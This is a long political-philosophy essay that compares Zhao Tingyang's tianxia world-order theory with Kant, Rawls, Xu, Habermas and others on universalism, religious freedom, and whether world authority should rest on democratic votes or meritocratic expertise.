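Zhao argues that peoples joining a world order would keep all their beliefs and customs. As Hendriks explains in *The Chinese Search for Cosmopolitan Nationhood* (2023), Zhao divides universalism into two kinds. A unilateral universalist declares one civilisation's values valid for everybody and makes enemies of those who resist. Zhao finds this attitude in the Roman Empire, in Christian missions and in the use of human rights to override other countries' sovereignty. A compatible universalist counts as universal only the values that allow different peoples to live together.

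In 2006 Zhao called universalism a form of fundamentalism, because it turns people who lack the favoured values into pagans. His own rule against imposing values comes from the *Book of Rites*, and its strictest form forbids even teaching one's values to others. His ideal is harmony, which he distinguishes from sameness in the 2009 article with an old story. A duke said he liked people who shared his opinions, because he thought agreement was harmony. His minister Yanzi answered that harmony was more like a good soup, and that nobody could bear a soup made only of water.

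Zhao's argument treats two meanings of "universal" as one. A value can be universal because somebody has spread it everywhere, or because it holds for everyone, whoever thought of it first. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had been fighting for their freedom since 1791, so when France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, it was not simply exporting a French value.

The ban on teaching is also hard to apply. Zhao's books on tianxia have appeared in half a dozen European languages, and he would presumably say that people chose to read them. A missionary who hands out pamphlets at a railway station could say the same. Many Christians and Muslims believe they have a duty to spread their faith, so a strict ban would stop them from living by their values. The rule makes much more sense as a ban on force and pressure.

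### The rewritten golden rule

In the interview with Hanafi, Zhao objected that the traditional golden rule, which forbids doing to others what you would not like them to do to you, lets the person acting decide what is good for both people. Someone who would welcome a stranger's attempt to convert him can press his religion on his neighbours without breaking the rule. Zhao's version is "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them." He considers it strictly reciprocal, and therefore truly universal.

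In 2006 he had described the West as looking at other people from the standpoint of the self, and China as starting from the other person. But the wording he now corrects is very close to Confucius's, and he told Hanafi that the new rule is more coherent than Christianity or Confucianism. His new position is fairer to the West, though it means giving up the claim that the Chinese tradition had already solved the problem.

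Kant also criticized the golden rule in a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He called it trivial and objected that a criminal could use it to argue with the judge, who would not want to go to prison either. The objection is stronger against Zhao's version. Under the traditional rule, the judge can at least reply that he would accept prison if he had committed the crime. That reply doesn't seem to help under Zhao's rule, which depends on what the criminal wants.

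People's dislikes can also conflict. Suppose the Muslims in a town want to broadcast the call to prayer and their neighbours don't want to hear it. Allowing the broadcast does something to the neighbours that they would not like, and banning it does the same to the Muslims. Zhao's rule is a useful warning to anyone who feels sure of knowing what is good for other people, but deciding a case like this also requires a view of what each side is entitled to.

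### Which differences can exist together?

Zhao tries to supply part of that view with an idea from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). Leibniz pointed out that many things that are possible on their own cannot exist together in the same world. One possible Caesar crosses the Rubicon and another turns back, but no world contains both. Leibniz called things "compossible" if they can exist together in one world. His God surveys every compossible set and creates the best, which combines the greatest variety with the simplest laws.

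Zhao told Hanafi that "compatibility", in roughly this sense, translates his ideal better than "harmony" does. In *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future*, Zhao (2024) draws the political conclusion that a community needs common beliefs and values, whereas tianxia is only a common system and has room for all kinds of religions and cultures.

Leibniz is an odd source of support for a principle of excluding nothing, because his God excludes nearly everything that is possible. Compatibility also doesn't determine what to exclude. Suppose faiths A and B each hold that nobody else may worship at a certain shrine, and faith C makes no claim to it. C is compatible with both A and B, but A and B are not compatible with each other. The largest compatible groups are {A, C} and {B, C}, and somebody has to choose between them. A and B could share the shrine if each dropped its exclusive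 claim. That would probably be the best outcome, but both would have to give up a religious belief.

Zhao's 2006 article has the same difficulty. He wrote there that nothing in the world can count as unacceptable, however strange it seems. This is hard to reconcile with his view that damaging harmony is the first political mistake, and only that view could guide a government.

His best evidence that faiths can coexist is China itself, where, he told Hanafi, most people don't hate the gods of others, and many have a long list of their own from Buddhism, Taoism, Christianity and local cults. He makes an exception for Muslim areas. The exception is important because people who are happy to add another god to their list are much easier to include than those who believe that there is only one God and that worshipping any other is a sin.

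### The imitation test and the universal law

Zhao has a second way to decide what a world order may allow, set out most fully in his article for the Berggruen Institute. He imagines players who each pursue their own interest and copy whatever works for others. Any clever strategy soon loses its advantage because everyone learns it. A strategy is irrational if it defeats itself when everyone adopts it. Hostility fails this test because, once everyone copies it, each player faces hostility from all the others.

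Kant's universal law test is very similar. He held that you should act only on a principle that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. His best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could no longer borrow money this way.

Both tests count against forcing your values on others. If every state resolved to impose its constitution on its neighbours, each would be trying to dictate to the others while they dictated to it. Kant's moral universalism therefore rules out much of what Zhao means by "universalism". It requires the Chinese to act on principles that everybody could act on, but not to adopt European customs.

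The tests give different reasons for obeying. Zhao relies on retaliation and calls tianxia an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no small group of newcomers can beat. The following payoffs show why that claim is doubtful.

| | The other player is hospitable | The other player is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| You are hospitable | You get 3 | You get 0 |
| You are hostile | You get 5 | You get 1 |

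If everyone copies hospitality, each player gets 3, and if everyone copies hostility, each gets 1, so only hospitality passes the imitation test. But in a world of hospitable players, a single hostile one gets 5 and does better than the rest. In a hostile world, a single hospitable player gets 0 while the others get 1. Hostility is therefore the stable strategy here, even though it fails Zhao's test. Things change if the same players meet repeatedly, because they can then punish hostility, and Zhao seems to have this in mind.

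Even so, some victims cannot retaliate. The Aztecs could not send a fleet to Spain, and Spain profited from its American empire for about three centuries. If the imitation test is meant to predict what will happen to conquerors, it did badly in this case. Zhao could reply that the test is hypothetical, and that Spain was wrong because conquest would be ruinous if everyone practised it. That argument is better, but it no longer depends on fear of revenge, and it is close to Kant's.

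Neither test is foolproof, because the result depends on how people describe what they are doing. The rule "Everyone should spread his own religion by force" would lead to endless war. But a believer may instead propose that everyone should spread the *true* religion by force, and he can will this consistently because he expects everyone to eventually agree with him. To answer him, Kant also needs his principle that people must never treat others merely as means, and Zhao needs his rewritten golden rule.

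### Kant on conquest and closed ports

Kant's principles leave open most of a people's way of life, including its language, worship, food and festivals, but not all of it. In the *Groundwork* he argued that nobody could will that everyone neglect their talents for a life of idleness and pleasure. He imagined that the South Sea islanders lived this way, a picture that owed more to European travel books than to the islanders' actual lives. But he did not think that governments could enforce a duty to develop one's talents. In his view, law covers only outward actions that affect other people's freedom, and he wrote in 1793 that no one may force their own idea of happiness on someone else.

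Kant's ban on forcible interference sets a similar limit between states. He rejected the excuse that a badly run country sets a scandalous example, because the example can serve as a warning. He made an exception only for a state that has already split in two, since helping one side then does not interfere with a functioning constitution. Zhao's world government could send a punitive expedition against a disobedient sub-state, so on this point Kant's league would interfere less with peoples.

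Kant's third definitive article contains his fiercest attack on European colonialism. He wrote that when Europeans "visited" America, Africa and the Spice Islands, they treated these places as lands without owners because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. In India they brought in soldiers under the pretence of setting up trading posts, then stirred up wars between the Indian states and spread famine. He called slavery in the Caribbean sugar islands the cruellest of all. These powers made a great show of their piety and thought of themselves as chosen, a kind of claim Zhao also rejects.

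The right of hospitality therefore protects hosts as well as visitors. Kant praised China, which by his account let Europeans come to its border but no further. He wrote that Japan admitted only the Dutch and kept them apart from its people like prisoners. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that Europeans could settle on land used by herders or hunters only by a contract that did not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. He rejected the excuse that settlement would civilise them.

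In earlier essays, Kant ranked the human races, with Europeans at the top. Kleingeld thinks he abandoned the ranking in the 1790s, but other scholars doubt it. His principles were sounder than some of the ways he applied them, since a rule for all persons gives little protection to people its author considers inferior.

Japan's policy also had victims whom Kant did not mention. Its rulers banned Christianity in 1614, and they tortured and killed Japanese converts who refused to give it up. Closing the ports protected the country from Spain and Portugal but did nothing for Japanese people who had learnt a foreign value and wanted to keep it.

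### Civilised and barbarian

Imperial Chinese scholars distinguished civilised peoples from barbarians, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a world without outsiders. According to Zarrow, Zhao replies that the distinction marked no border, because the barbarians also lived within the same world and had partly mutual relations with its centre. Xu adds that the line was cultural, not racial, so people could cross it in either direction. For example, the Han Chinese, who once sat on mats, adopted folding stools from the Hu, a grassland people, and eventually changed to chairs, while many Hu became Chinese.

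Zarrow answers that a shifting boundary is still a boundary. Koreans and Vietnamese had close contact with China, yet they did not really see themselves as insiders and worked hard to maintain their own borders. He also doubts that the Dzungars, a Mongol people whom Qing armies largely destroyed in the 1750s, ever accepted the emperor's claim to stand for tianxia.

A cultural line is less harsh than a racial one because people can cross it. But if barbarians become civilised by adopting the values of tianxia, they are included by converting. Callahan's main criticism of Zhao is similar. He argues that an order which claims to include everyone deals with difference by transforming it, and so brings back imperial China's hierarchy in a modern form. Zhao gives this criticism some support in his 2006 article, where he writes that Chinese politics aims to turn enemies into friends and to "transform"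 the bad into the good.

Zhao replies that outsiders came because Han culture attracted them. That was sometimes true, and attracting people is different from conquering them. But Zarrow notes that the empire also used coercive assimilation, and the Han could be coerced too. In 1645 the Manchus, who had just taken Beijing, ordered Han men to shave their foreheads and wear a queue or be executed. Zhao counts the Manchus among the peoples who took up the theory of tianxia, yet they still imposed their own customs.

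Hendriks describes a more recent parallel. In 1943 the Japanese philosopher Nishida Kitaro wrote that Japan had a unique mission to free the peoples of East Asia and create a "worldly world" that would respect each nation's particular character. At the time, Japan ruled much of the region by military force. The example shows that a doctrine of harmony can serve a conqueror as well as a doctrine of universal values can, though it doesn't refute Zhao any more than Europe's talk of a civilising mission refutes Kant.

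Some Chinese writers are still confident that their culture could not dominate others. The political philosopher Jiang Shigong maintains that, for this reason, China would not dominate anyone if it led the world. The literary theorist Jin Huimin disagrees, and thinks China will be truly universal only when it accepts that it is one nation among others. Jin's view is more convincing, because people who are certain that their culture cannot dominate have no reason to check whether it does.

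### How little can a world order demand?

Xu proposes a "new tianxia" to meet these objections. He admits that the old empire expanded through violence and enslavement, and his version would make all states equal. He also draws on the Taiwanese philosopher Qian Yongxiang to distinguish between ways of making values universal. Some people try to do it by conquering others, and some, including liberals in Xu's view, try to do it by claiming a neutral position above every culture. Xu prefers a universality that comes from mutual recognition and dialogue. Its content would be a "thin minimalist ethics", limited to what the world's civilisations already agree on.

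Within a democracy, Rawls looked for an "overlapping consensus", a set of political principles that people of different faiths can each accept for their own reasons. Xu thinks a country needs richer common values than that. Between peoples, Rawls relied on human rights, but Xu thinks people across the world can share only thinner values than these.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls argued that liberal peoples should accept "decent" non-liberal peoples as equals, without pressing them to become liberal. A decent people is not aggressive and secures basic rights such as life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its government consults the main groups in society, and its judges sincerely believe that the law serves the common good. Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other faiths can worship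 freely.

Rawls did not require every society to hold elections or grant equal religious liberty, and liberals such as the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan have criticized him for conceding too much. Tan argues that liberals who defend dissenters at home should also defend them abroad. Xu's theory is more vulnerable to this objection than Rawls's, because the more a world order respects governments as equals, the less it can do for people those governments mistreat.

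In *Whither Chinese IR?*, Chu (2020) chose to criticize Xu's theory because it explicitly tries to avoid ethnocentrism, and still found internal tensions in it. One is in Xu's remarks on China's minorities. Xu praises the Qing for letting Mongols and Tibetans keep their own religious institutions, and says that China now respects minorities' beliefs too little and gives them too little self-rule. Yet he also wants a unified citizen identity, and thinks the law has sometimes been too lenient with minorities.

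### A state that punishes people for leaving its religion

Suppose a world order guarantees free migration, and one of its member states punishes leaving the official religion with five years in prison. A woman there loses her faith and says so.

| | May the state keep this law? | What may outsiders do? | What can she count on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Apparently, as part of its own norms and values | Supervise, and punish a breach of universal law | Freedom to move to any state and work there |
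| Kant | No, because citizens could not have consented to it | Criticise, but not interfere by force | A right to visit, and no expulsion that would be fatal |
| Rawls | No, because it denies basic liberty of conscience | Criticise and apply pressure, with force only in grave cases | A right to emigrate |
| Xu | It depends on what the world's civilisations agree on | Respect its sovereignty within that agreement | Whatever the agreement includes |

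Zhao's rewritten golden rule leads to opposite conclusions in this case, depending on who the "others" are. The woman would not like the state to imprison her, so the rule condemns the law. But the state would not like the world government to overturn its law, so the rule also forbids intervention. Zhao usually writes about peoples and cultures, which favours the state. His test of mutual gain doesn't help her either, since repeal would benefit her but displease the clergy.

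Under Zhao's system, she could still migrate freely, so she could settle abroad and take a job. This is a large advantage over Kant's hospitality, which would let her visit another country but would not entitle her to stay. The host could not send her home if she would be executed there, but it might be able to if she faced five years in prison.

Free migration only works if her state lets her go. If the police arrest her the day after she speaks, she can't use her right to leave for five years. To guarantee that right, the world government would have to forbid the state to imprison people for leaving the faith, or at least require it to release anyone who asks to emigrate. Either order would override one of the state's religious laws. Zhao therefore can't promise both full independence in values and free migration for everyone, and free migration seems the more important promise to keep.

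Even then, emigration would not help a woman who wants to stay with her children or look after her parents. In theory, Kant's principles suit her better. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he argued that a people could not bind itself to a fixed creed that nobody may publicly question, because this would block further progress. By that argument, the law is unjust even if most citizens support it. But his league has no means of changing it, so she would have to wait for reform at home.

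Xu's approach does worst here, because there is no consensus on her case. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the text included a right to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended that right with a verse from the Quran. Muslims themselves disagreed, so a consensus between "civilisations" would depend on which Muslims the others consulted.

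### Is recognition a demand to conform?

Zhao wants more than loyalty from sub-states. He expects every level to govern in the same way, and in 2006 he called for levels that are "essentially homogenous or homological". He might say that the world government's power to recognise sub-states concerns politics and leaves culture alone. Even so, a people could keep its music and religion but apparently not a very different form of government.

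For some peoples, the form of government is part of the religion. Before the 1950s, the Dalai Lama was both Tibet's ruler and its most revered religious figure. Even if a world government left every monastery open, refusing to recognise such a state would ask Tibetans to change their beliefs about authority.

Zhao's best defence would be to require very little for recognition. States today generally recognise a state because it controls a territory, without having to approve of how it governs. A world government could ask only that a sub-state keep the peace, obey the common laws and let people leave. The state in the example would have to stop imprisoning people who leave its religion, but its citizens could go on believing that they are sinners. That is a demand to conform, but only in how people treat one another. Kant draws the line between law and belief in much the same place, and a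 world order probably can't include everyone while demanding less.

Kant asks for more than this, because he wants every state to become a republic. But he states the requirement openly, and a people that dislikes it can stay out of the league. Zhao lets a future world government set the standard, so a people thinking of joining cannot know how much it would have to change.

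## Should world authority rest on votes or on good government?

Zhao would let a future world government decide which peoples to recognise, which raises the question of what entitles it to decide. Supporters of democracy answer that citizens must authorise their rulers, normally by voting. Defenders of political meritocracy, the selection of leaders for ability and virtue, think that a government earns its authority by governing well. Kant's republican constitution rests on laws to which citizens *could* consent, so it is open to argument whether they must actually do so.

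The two answers often justify similar governments, because voters like competent leaders, who in turn like public support. They conflict when a majority wants something that well-informed officials consider harmful.

### Democracy above and below the state

Held and the Italian scholar Daniele Archibugi developed the idea of cosmopolitan democracy at the end of the Cold War. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), they define it as an attempt to create democratic government at several levels, from local to global. At the United Nations today, a Brazilian who dislikes her government's policy on the Amazon is represented only by that government. Under cosmopolitan democracy, she could also vote for a world deputy who opposed the policy.

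The basic principle is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. Held assigned decisions to levels of government by asking how many people a problem affects and across how many borders, how badly it affects them, and whether a lower level could deal with it. A city would run its own buses, the countries along a river would decide together about its dams, and everybody would have a say on greenhouse gases. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), he proposed starting with regional parliaments, cross-border referendums and a second chamber at the UN. In the longer term, he hoped for a global parliament and for states to gradually transfer some of their military power to regional and global bodies.

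This would help people who are ignored under the present system. Held (2010) complained in *Cosmopolitanism* that global governance marginalises economically weak states and therefore their entire populations. Citizens of stronger states have a milder version of the same problem. Lupel (2005) argues in *Held, Habermas and Democratic Legitimacy beyond the Nation-State* that the public has less room for effective input as government moves beyond national institutions.

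The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. A dam would flood a valley, but without it a distant city would go without electricity. Somebody has to choose the voters before the vote, and that choice may settle the result. Equal votes also do little to protect people who have more at stake than others. The inhabitants of a low-lying island could lose their country to rising seas, yet billions of people with much less to lose could outvote them. Held therefore wanted a charter of rights that no majority could override, so even his democracy doesn't rest on votes alone.

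Robert Dahl, an American political scientist and one of the best-known critics of global democracy, thought that citizens lose influence as the political unit grows. In a world parliament of 1,000 members, each deputy would represent about 8.3 million people, and meeting each of them for ten minutes would take 158 years without a break. But that is only about three times as many people as a member of the lower house of India's parliament represents on average (some 2.7 million), and that system more or less works.

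Others, such as the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, think it is enough to make international organisations more accountable, without a directly elected world parliament. Governments have not gone much further than that. Archibugi and Held admitted in 2011 that most of the proposals of the previous two decades had produced no results.

### Counting people or counting states

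A world parliament would need a rule for dividing its votes. The following shares use rounded United Nations population estimates for 2026 and include children.

| Country | Population | Share of votes if people count equally | Share if the 193 UN members count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.48 billion | 17.8% | 0.5% |
| China | 1.41 billion | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| United States | 349 million | 4.2% | 0.5% |
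| Germany | 84 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tuvalu | about 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

If people count equally, the seven most populous countries have just over half the votes. If states count equally, as they do in the UN General Assembly, the 97 smallest members have a majority of the votes with less than 5 per cent of the world's people, and a citizen of Tuvalu has roughly 150,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India.

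The European Union compromises between giving states equal weight and giving people equal weight. Germany has 96 seats in the European Parliament and Malta has 6, so a Maltese voter counts for about nine times as much as a German one. Most EU laws also need the support of 55 per cent of member governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's people. A world parliament could copy both rules.

These shares would matter less if deputies from different countries sat together by party, as they do in the European Parliament. Indian and German socialists might then vote together against Indian and German conservatives. But this requires free elections, and China has no competitive national elections. If its government appointed the Chinese deputies, it would control a bloc of 17 per cent. If the parliament admitted only elected deputies, more than a billion Chinese people would have no representatives.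 The same dilemma would arise for every other dictatorship.

### Law without a world state

Habermas hoped to avoid most of these difficulties by giving the world organisation less to do. In *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society* (2005), he argued that Kant thought he had to choose between a world republic and a loose league partly because he assumed that every constitution must belong to a state. A constitution can also limit powers that already exist, so the world could have one without a world government.

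At the top of Habermas's scheme, a reformed United Nations would secure only peace and human rights. Below it, regional bodies such as the European Union would negotiate over energy, the environment and finance, where the rich and the poor have conflicting interests. States, below them, would keep their police and armies, but the Security Council would decide when states could use force, except in urgent self-defence. Habermas's model for this is EU law, which binds member states even though they are much more powerful than the Union and do most of the enforcing.

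He conceded that no unbroken chain of elections would connect citizens to the world organisation, and that consulting charities and campaign groups would not create one. But he thought the organisation might not need one, because protecting peace and human rights involves applying law more than making political choices. He later proposed that world citizens as well as states should count as founders of the constitution.

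Habermas is right that a body with a narrow task needs less authorisation than one that can tax people or redistribute their income. But sending soldiers into a civil war, even to stop a massacre, is a very political choice. His scheme also depends on states cooperating while they keep their armies. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and then vetoed the Security Council resolution deploring the invasion.

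Zhao objects to Habermas's broader belief that the better argument would tend to win if people could argue freely and as equals. In 2009 he made the same complaint about this belief as about the United Nations, that people can understand a demand without accepting it. He distinguished minds, which arguments can reach, from hearts, which he thought unwilling to make concessions. His later essay *A Feasible Smart Democracy* (Zhao, 2021) mentions a Chinese phrase for someone whose mouth is convinced but whose heart is not.

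In many conflicts a vote will leave some people unconvinced, but that lasting disagreement is a reason to vote. Discussion has to end before everyone agrees, and the losers can usually accept the result because they may win next time. A ruling by wise officials would also leave some people unconvinced, and it would give them less hope of reversing it.

### Reading the people's heart

In 2006 Zhao wrote that a ruler needs the people's heart both to take power and to keep it. A ruler may found a new regime to rescue people from a terrible situation if most of them welcome him, and he must then maintain the kind of order that most of them want. Zhao thinks the best evidence of the people's heart is whom they freely choose to follow. He considers elections worse evidence because money spoils them, the media mislead voters and people vote tactically.

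Zhao combines this with what he calls the "unspoken theory" of the Chinese tradition, that most people do not know what is best for them but the elite do. On this view, the elite should therefore decide for the people, and the main ethical problem is whether the elite's concern for them is sincere.

The two ideas seem to conflict because, as Gosepath objected in Berlin, people who know too little can't tell whether their ruler is good. Zhao could answer that people recognise good results, much as a patient can tell that a treatment worked without being able to prescribe it. That is plausible, but elections also let people judge results. Voters who know very little about economics can still vote out a government if they have become poorer under it.

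Choosing whom to follow also requires alternatives. A farmer under the Zhou could move to the land of a better lord, and the lords could learn from his departure. Nobody can move away from a world government. Migration might still show which sub-states people prefer, but not whether they accept the world government itself.

Frightened people also hide their opinions. In November 1989 the Romanian Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader. A month later he called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he had public support, and the crowd began to boo. He fled the next day. Anyone watching earlier rallies would have seen only cheering crowds, whereas a secret ballot would have let people oppose him safely.

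Zhao and colleagues report that, at the Berlin discussion in 2019, Pfannkuche argued that Zhao's account of legitimacy was circular. Ideally everybody would agree to the rules. Since that is impossible, a majority could decide, but majorities make mistakes, so Zhao appeals to the people's heart. He then defines the people's heart as what is good for everyone and would therefore be accepted by everyone, which brings back the unanimity he had given up as impossible. Zhao admitted the circularity and said that philosophy may not be able to avoid such circles. He also admitted that "people's heart" has no clear definition, but insisted that it differs from what people want, just as good teaching may differ from what students would like to learn.

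The comparison with teaching is fair, since people do sometimes want things that harm them. But students can check much of what their teachers say, and they eventually leave school. Robin Celikates, another philosopher at the Free University, asked who would ultimately decide what counts as harmony or the common interest, since defining them is a political act. If the elite define the people's needs and also decide whether they have met them, the people's heart can't act as a check on the elite.

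### Do elites know better?

Voters often know very little. For example, fewer than half of Americans can name a single Supreme Court justice, according to Cardiff University's *Not so Ignorant After All* (2020). It doesn't follow that a small, well-informed group would make better decisions.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a large majority can be far more reliable than its members, as Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive Democracy* (2013) explains. Suppose one of two policies is better for everyone and each voter has a 60 per cent chance of picking it. A majority of 101 such voters will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A majority of five experts, each right 80 per cent of the time, will be right about 94 per cent of the time. The ordinary voters do better because there are more of them and their errors tend to cancel out.

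The result depends on the voters making their mistakes independently and being right more often than not. If each of 101 voters has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Zhao's complaint about the media is therefore serious. He calls the present system "publicracy", in which rich and powerful groups use online platforms and advertising to manufacture the opinions that people express at the polls. If the same false story misleads millions of people, their errors will not cancel out. But experts who studied at the same universities and read the same journals also tend to share mistakes, and a committee of five has fewer outsiders to correct them.

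### Arrow's theorem

In 2006 Zhao also used Arrow's theorem against international democracy. According to the theorem, no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the common ranking.
- The common ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
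- No one person's preferences always prevail.

The three countries that had to choose between a dam, a canal and a treaty could not settle on a plan, because a majority preferred the dam to the canal, the canal to the treaty, and the treaty to the dam. A chairman who put two of the plans to a vote, and then the winner against the third, could get any result he liked by choosing the order. To get the treaty, for example, he would start with the dam against the canal. The dam would win and then lose to the treaty.

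The theorem applies equally to officials who try to infer what people want. Using their own judgment instead doesn't help if they disagree. Three officials who had studied the river for years might rank the plans in the same three ways as the countries, and a chairman could manipulate them just as easily. A single official could avoid this by imposing his own ranking, but that would break the condition that no one person's preferences always prevail.

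In 2009 Zhao cited Arrow for a different claim, that strategic voting distorts democracy. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the relevant theorem in the 1970s. Roughly, if a vote has three or more possible winners and no single voter always decides the result, some voters will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. The theorem also applies to a committee of professors.

By 2021 Zhao had decided that these paradoxes "can be ignored", since perfection exists only in logic and mathematics. This is sensible, but it removes one of his reasons for preferring tianxia to democracy.

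### Two votes and two committees

Zhao's later proposal, which he calls "smart democracy", gives ordinary people a real role, and he told the Berlin meeting that a new tianxia could use it. He took the idea from the *Book of Documents*, in which the sage Jizi advises the Zhou king on how to settle difficult questions. Jizi counted five opinions: those of the king, the ministers and the common people, and the results of two divinations. If both divinations were unfavourable, the plan had to be dropped, even if the king, ministers and people all supported it. Zhao treats divination as the expert knowledge of its time and replaces the two divinations with a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars.

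The public votes first, and two expert committees then decide whether its choice is feasible. If one committee objects, the plan has to wait, and if both do, the public has to think of another. Zhao describes this as a separation of powers in which the people decide what is desirable and the experts decide what is possible.

In the public vote, each person may cast one vote for a candidate and one against. In Zhao's example, candidate A gets 51 per cent for and 31 per cent against, a net score of 20, and candidate B gets 41 per cent for and 11 per cent against, a net score of 30. B wins although more people support A. Zhao hopes this system would reward candidates who avoid making enemies and protect minorities.

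Zhao's rule, which gives each voter one vote for a candidate and one against, would often fail in a race between two candidates. In his example, most of A's supporters have not used their negative vote. If A's supporters cast negative votes against B equal to another 10 per cent of the electorate, the scores would tie at 20, and A would win because Zhao breaks ties in favour of the candidate with more positive votes. If everybody uses both votes, the candidate with a simple majority always wins. The rule therefore doesn't solve the problem Zhao designed it for, in which a candidate wins by promising 51 per cent of the people a gain at the expense of the other 49 per cent. The 51 per cent would vote for that candidate and against the rival, and the candidate would win by a net score of 2 to −2.

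With three candidates, the rule can change who wins. Suppose 45 per cent vote for X and against Y, 40 per cent vote for Y and against X, and the remaining 15 per cent vote for Z and against nobody. The net scores are 5 for X, −5 for Y and 15 for Z, so Z wins. Z's victory might spare a divided country from rule by either extreme, but 85 per cent of voters would not have voted for the winner.

The committees raise a more serious problem, because feasibility is rarely purely technical. Suppose people vote to close every coal-fired power station within ten years, and engineers estimate that this would bring a 5 per cent risk of serious blackouts. The engineers may well be right about the risk, but they have no special knowledge of whether it is worth taking. A committee that rejects the plan as "not feasible" has made that choice for everyone. The delay also helps the people who profit from coal.

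### More institutional versions of merit

Bai and Bell describe the institutions of a meritocracy in more detail. In *Against Political Equality* (2020), Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University, proposes a legislature with two chambers, one elected and one whose members are selected by examination or for good service in lower offices. He also wants the rule of law and basic liberties, so he is not defending one-party rule. One of his main arguments is that elected politicians neglect people who can't vote for them, such as foreigners and future generations. A world parliament would solve half of that problem, because nobody would be a foreigner, but future generations would still need someone to represent them.

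Bell, a Canadian political theorist, defends an ideal based partly on China's present system. The Arabic edition of his book *The China Model* opens with a video that contrasts Barack Obama's rapid rise, through an election campaign costing hundreds of millions of dollars, with Xi Jinping's decades of promotion from local office to the top. Replying to critics in *论中国垂直模式的民主尚贤制* ("On China's Vertical Model of Democratic Meritocracy"), Bell (2018) summarises the ideal as democracy at the bottom, experiments in the middle and meritocracy at the top. He thinks electing the top leaders would undermine this ideal.

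Long experience is an advantage in a ruler. But an official who depends on promotion has a strong reason to please his superiors, and Xi, whose father had been a vice-premier, did not rise through ability alone. Confucians also disagree about how leaders should be chosen. In *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China* (Bell and Zhang, 2025), the constitutional scholar Zhang Qianfan draws on the same tradition as Bell and argues that China should elect its leaders.

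### Who would choose the wise?

Bell's system relies on a single organisation, the Communist Party, to train officials and compare their records. No similar organisation exists at the world level, and whoever created one would have great power over who ruled. Bai's examinations would need a syllabus and a language, and both would favour some countries over others.

When Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts, Zhao admitted that this is always a problem and suggested relying on reputation, for example by choosing scientists who have won important prizes. Most winners of the science Nobels have worked in the United States or western Europe. Zhao's scheme, which he intended as an alternative to Western dominance, could therefore give Western professors a veto over the rest of the world. Quotas would help, but governments would quarrel over them. The Mises Institute, an American libertarian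 organisation, makes a similar objection to the philosopher Jason Brennan's suggestion that better-informed citizens should have more voting power. It argues that politicians would control how the extra votes were handed out.

A democracy also has to decide who may vote and where to draw the constituencies, and politicians manipulate both decisions. But after that, millions of people choose the winner, and they are harder to control than a nominating committee.

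### Mistakes, dismissals and dissent

Rulers of every kind make mistakes, so a good system of government needs a way to discover them. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. According to the economist Amartya Sen, the government came to believe that it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Sen observed that no famine of this kind has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report the hunger and governments fear losing the next election.

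Sen and the economist Jean Drèze also found that India, a democracy, let more people die of ordinary hunger and disease over the following decades than China did. Elections seem to work better against sudden disasters, which make news, than against chronic ones. This is a good argument for having independent experts publish what they find, but not for giving them the final decision.

Choosing rulers for their competence also doesn't help if the public can't remove those who prove incompetent. Zhao (2024), in *Rumo a uma democracia esperta* ("Towards a Smart Democracy"), grants that elections make violent revolution less likely, because waiting for the next election is easier. He would exclude members from his committees if their wealth grew without explanation, but he gives the public no way to dismiss an honest expert who is repeatedly wrong.

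Bell relies on collective leadership, term limits and age limits to prevent abuses of power, but term limits do little good if the leader can have them removed. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in March 2018, some months before Bell's reply to critics appeared. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 at 69, although his predecessors had generally followed a custom of retiring at 68.

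The European Union has shown how experts and elected representatives can work together. In 1999 a committee of independent experts reported fraud and mismanagement in the European Commission. The European Parliament had the power to dismiss the whole Commission and seemed ready to use it, so all twenty commissioners resigned the same night.

The treatment of dissenters is a harder problem for democrats. Pfannkuche told Zhao that every large society contains minorities whose aims the majority ignores, and that a world state would contain even more of them. A worldwide majority might well vote to punish blasphemy or homosexuality. He suggested freedom to migrate and different laws for different regions, though neither would do much for a dissenter who wanted to stay where she was. Held's charter of rights would protect her better if courts could enforce it against a majority.

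A meritocracy needs dissent too, because its rulers can't be well informed without it. Bell wants citizens outside the government to have the right to supervise and advise it. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had privately warned colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS. They withdrew the reprimand and apologised in March, after he had died of Covid-19. Li had the kind of knowledge a meritocracy is supposed to value, but he had no protection against officials who did not want to hear it.

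## Would tianxia avoid the despotism Kant feared in a world state?

Kant thought a world republic was right in theory, but he warned twice that a world state might end in despotism. Foreign newspapers could report what the Wuhan police had done to Li Wenliang, whereas a critic silenced by a world government could not turn to a foreign press or escape to a foreign country.

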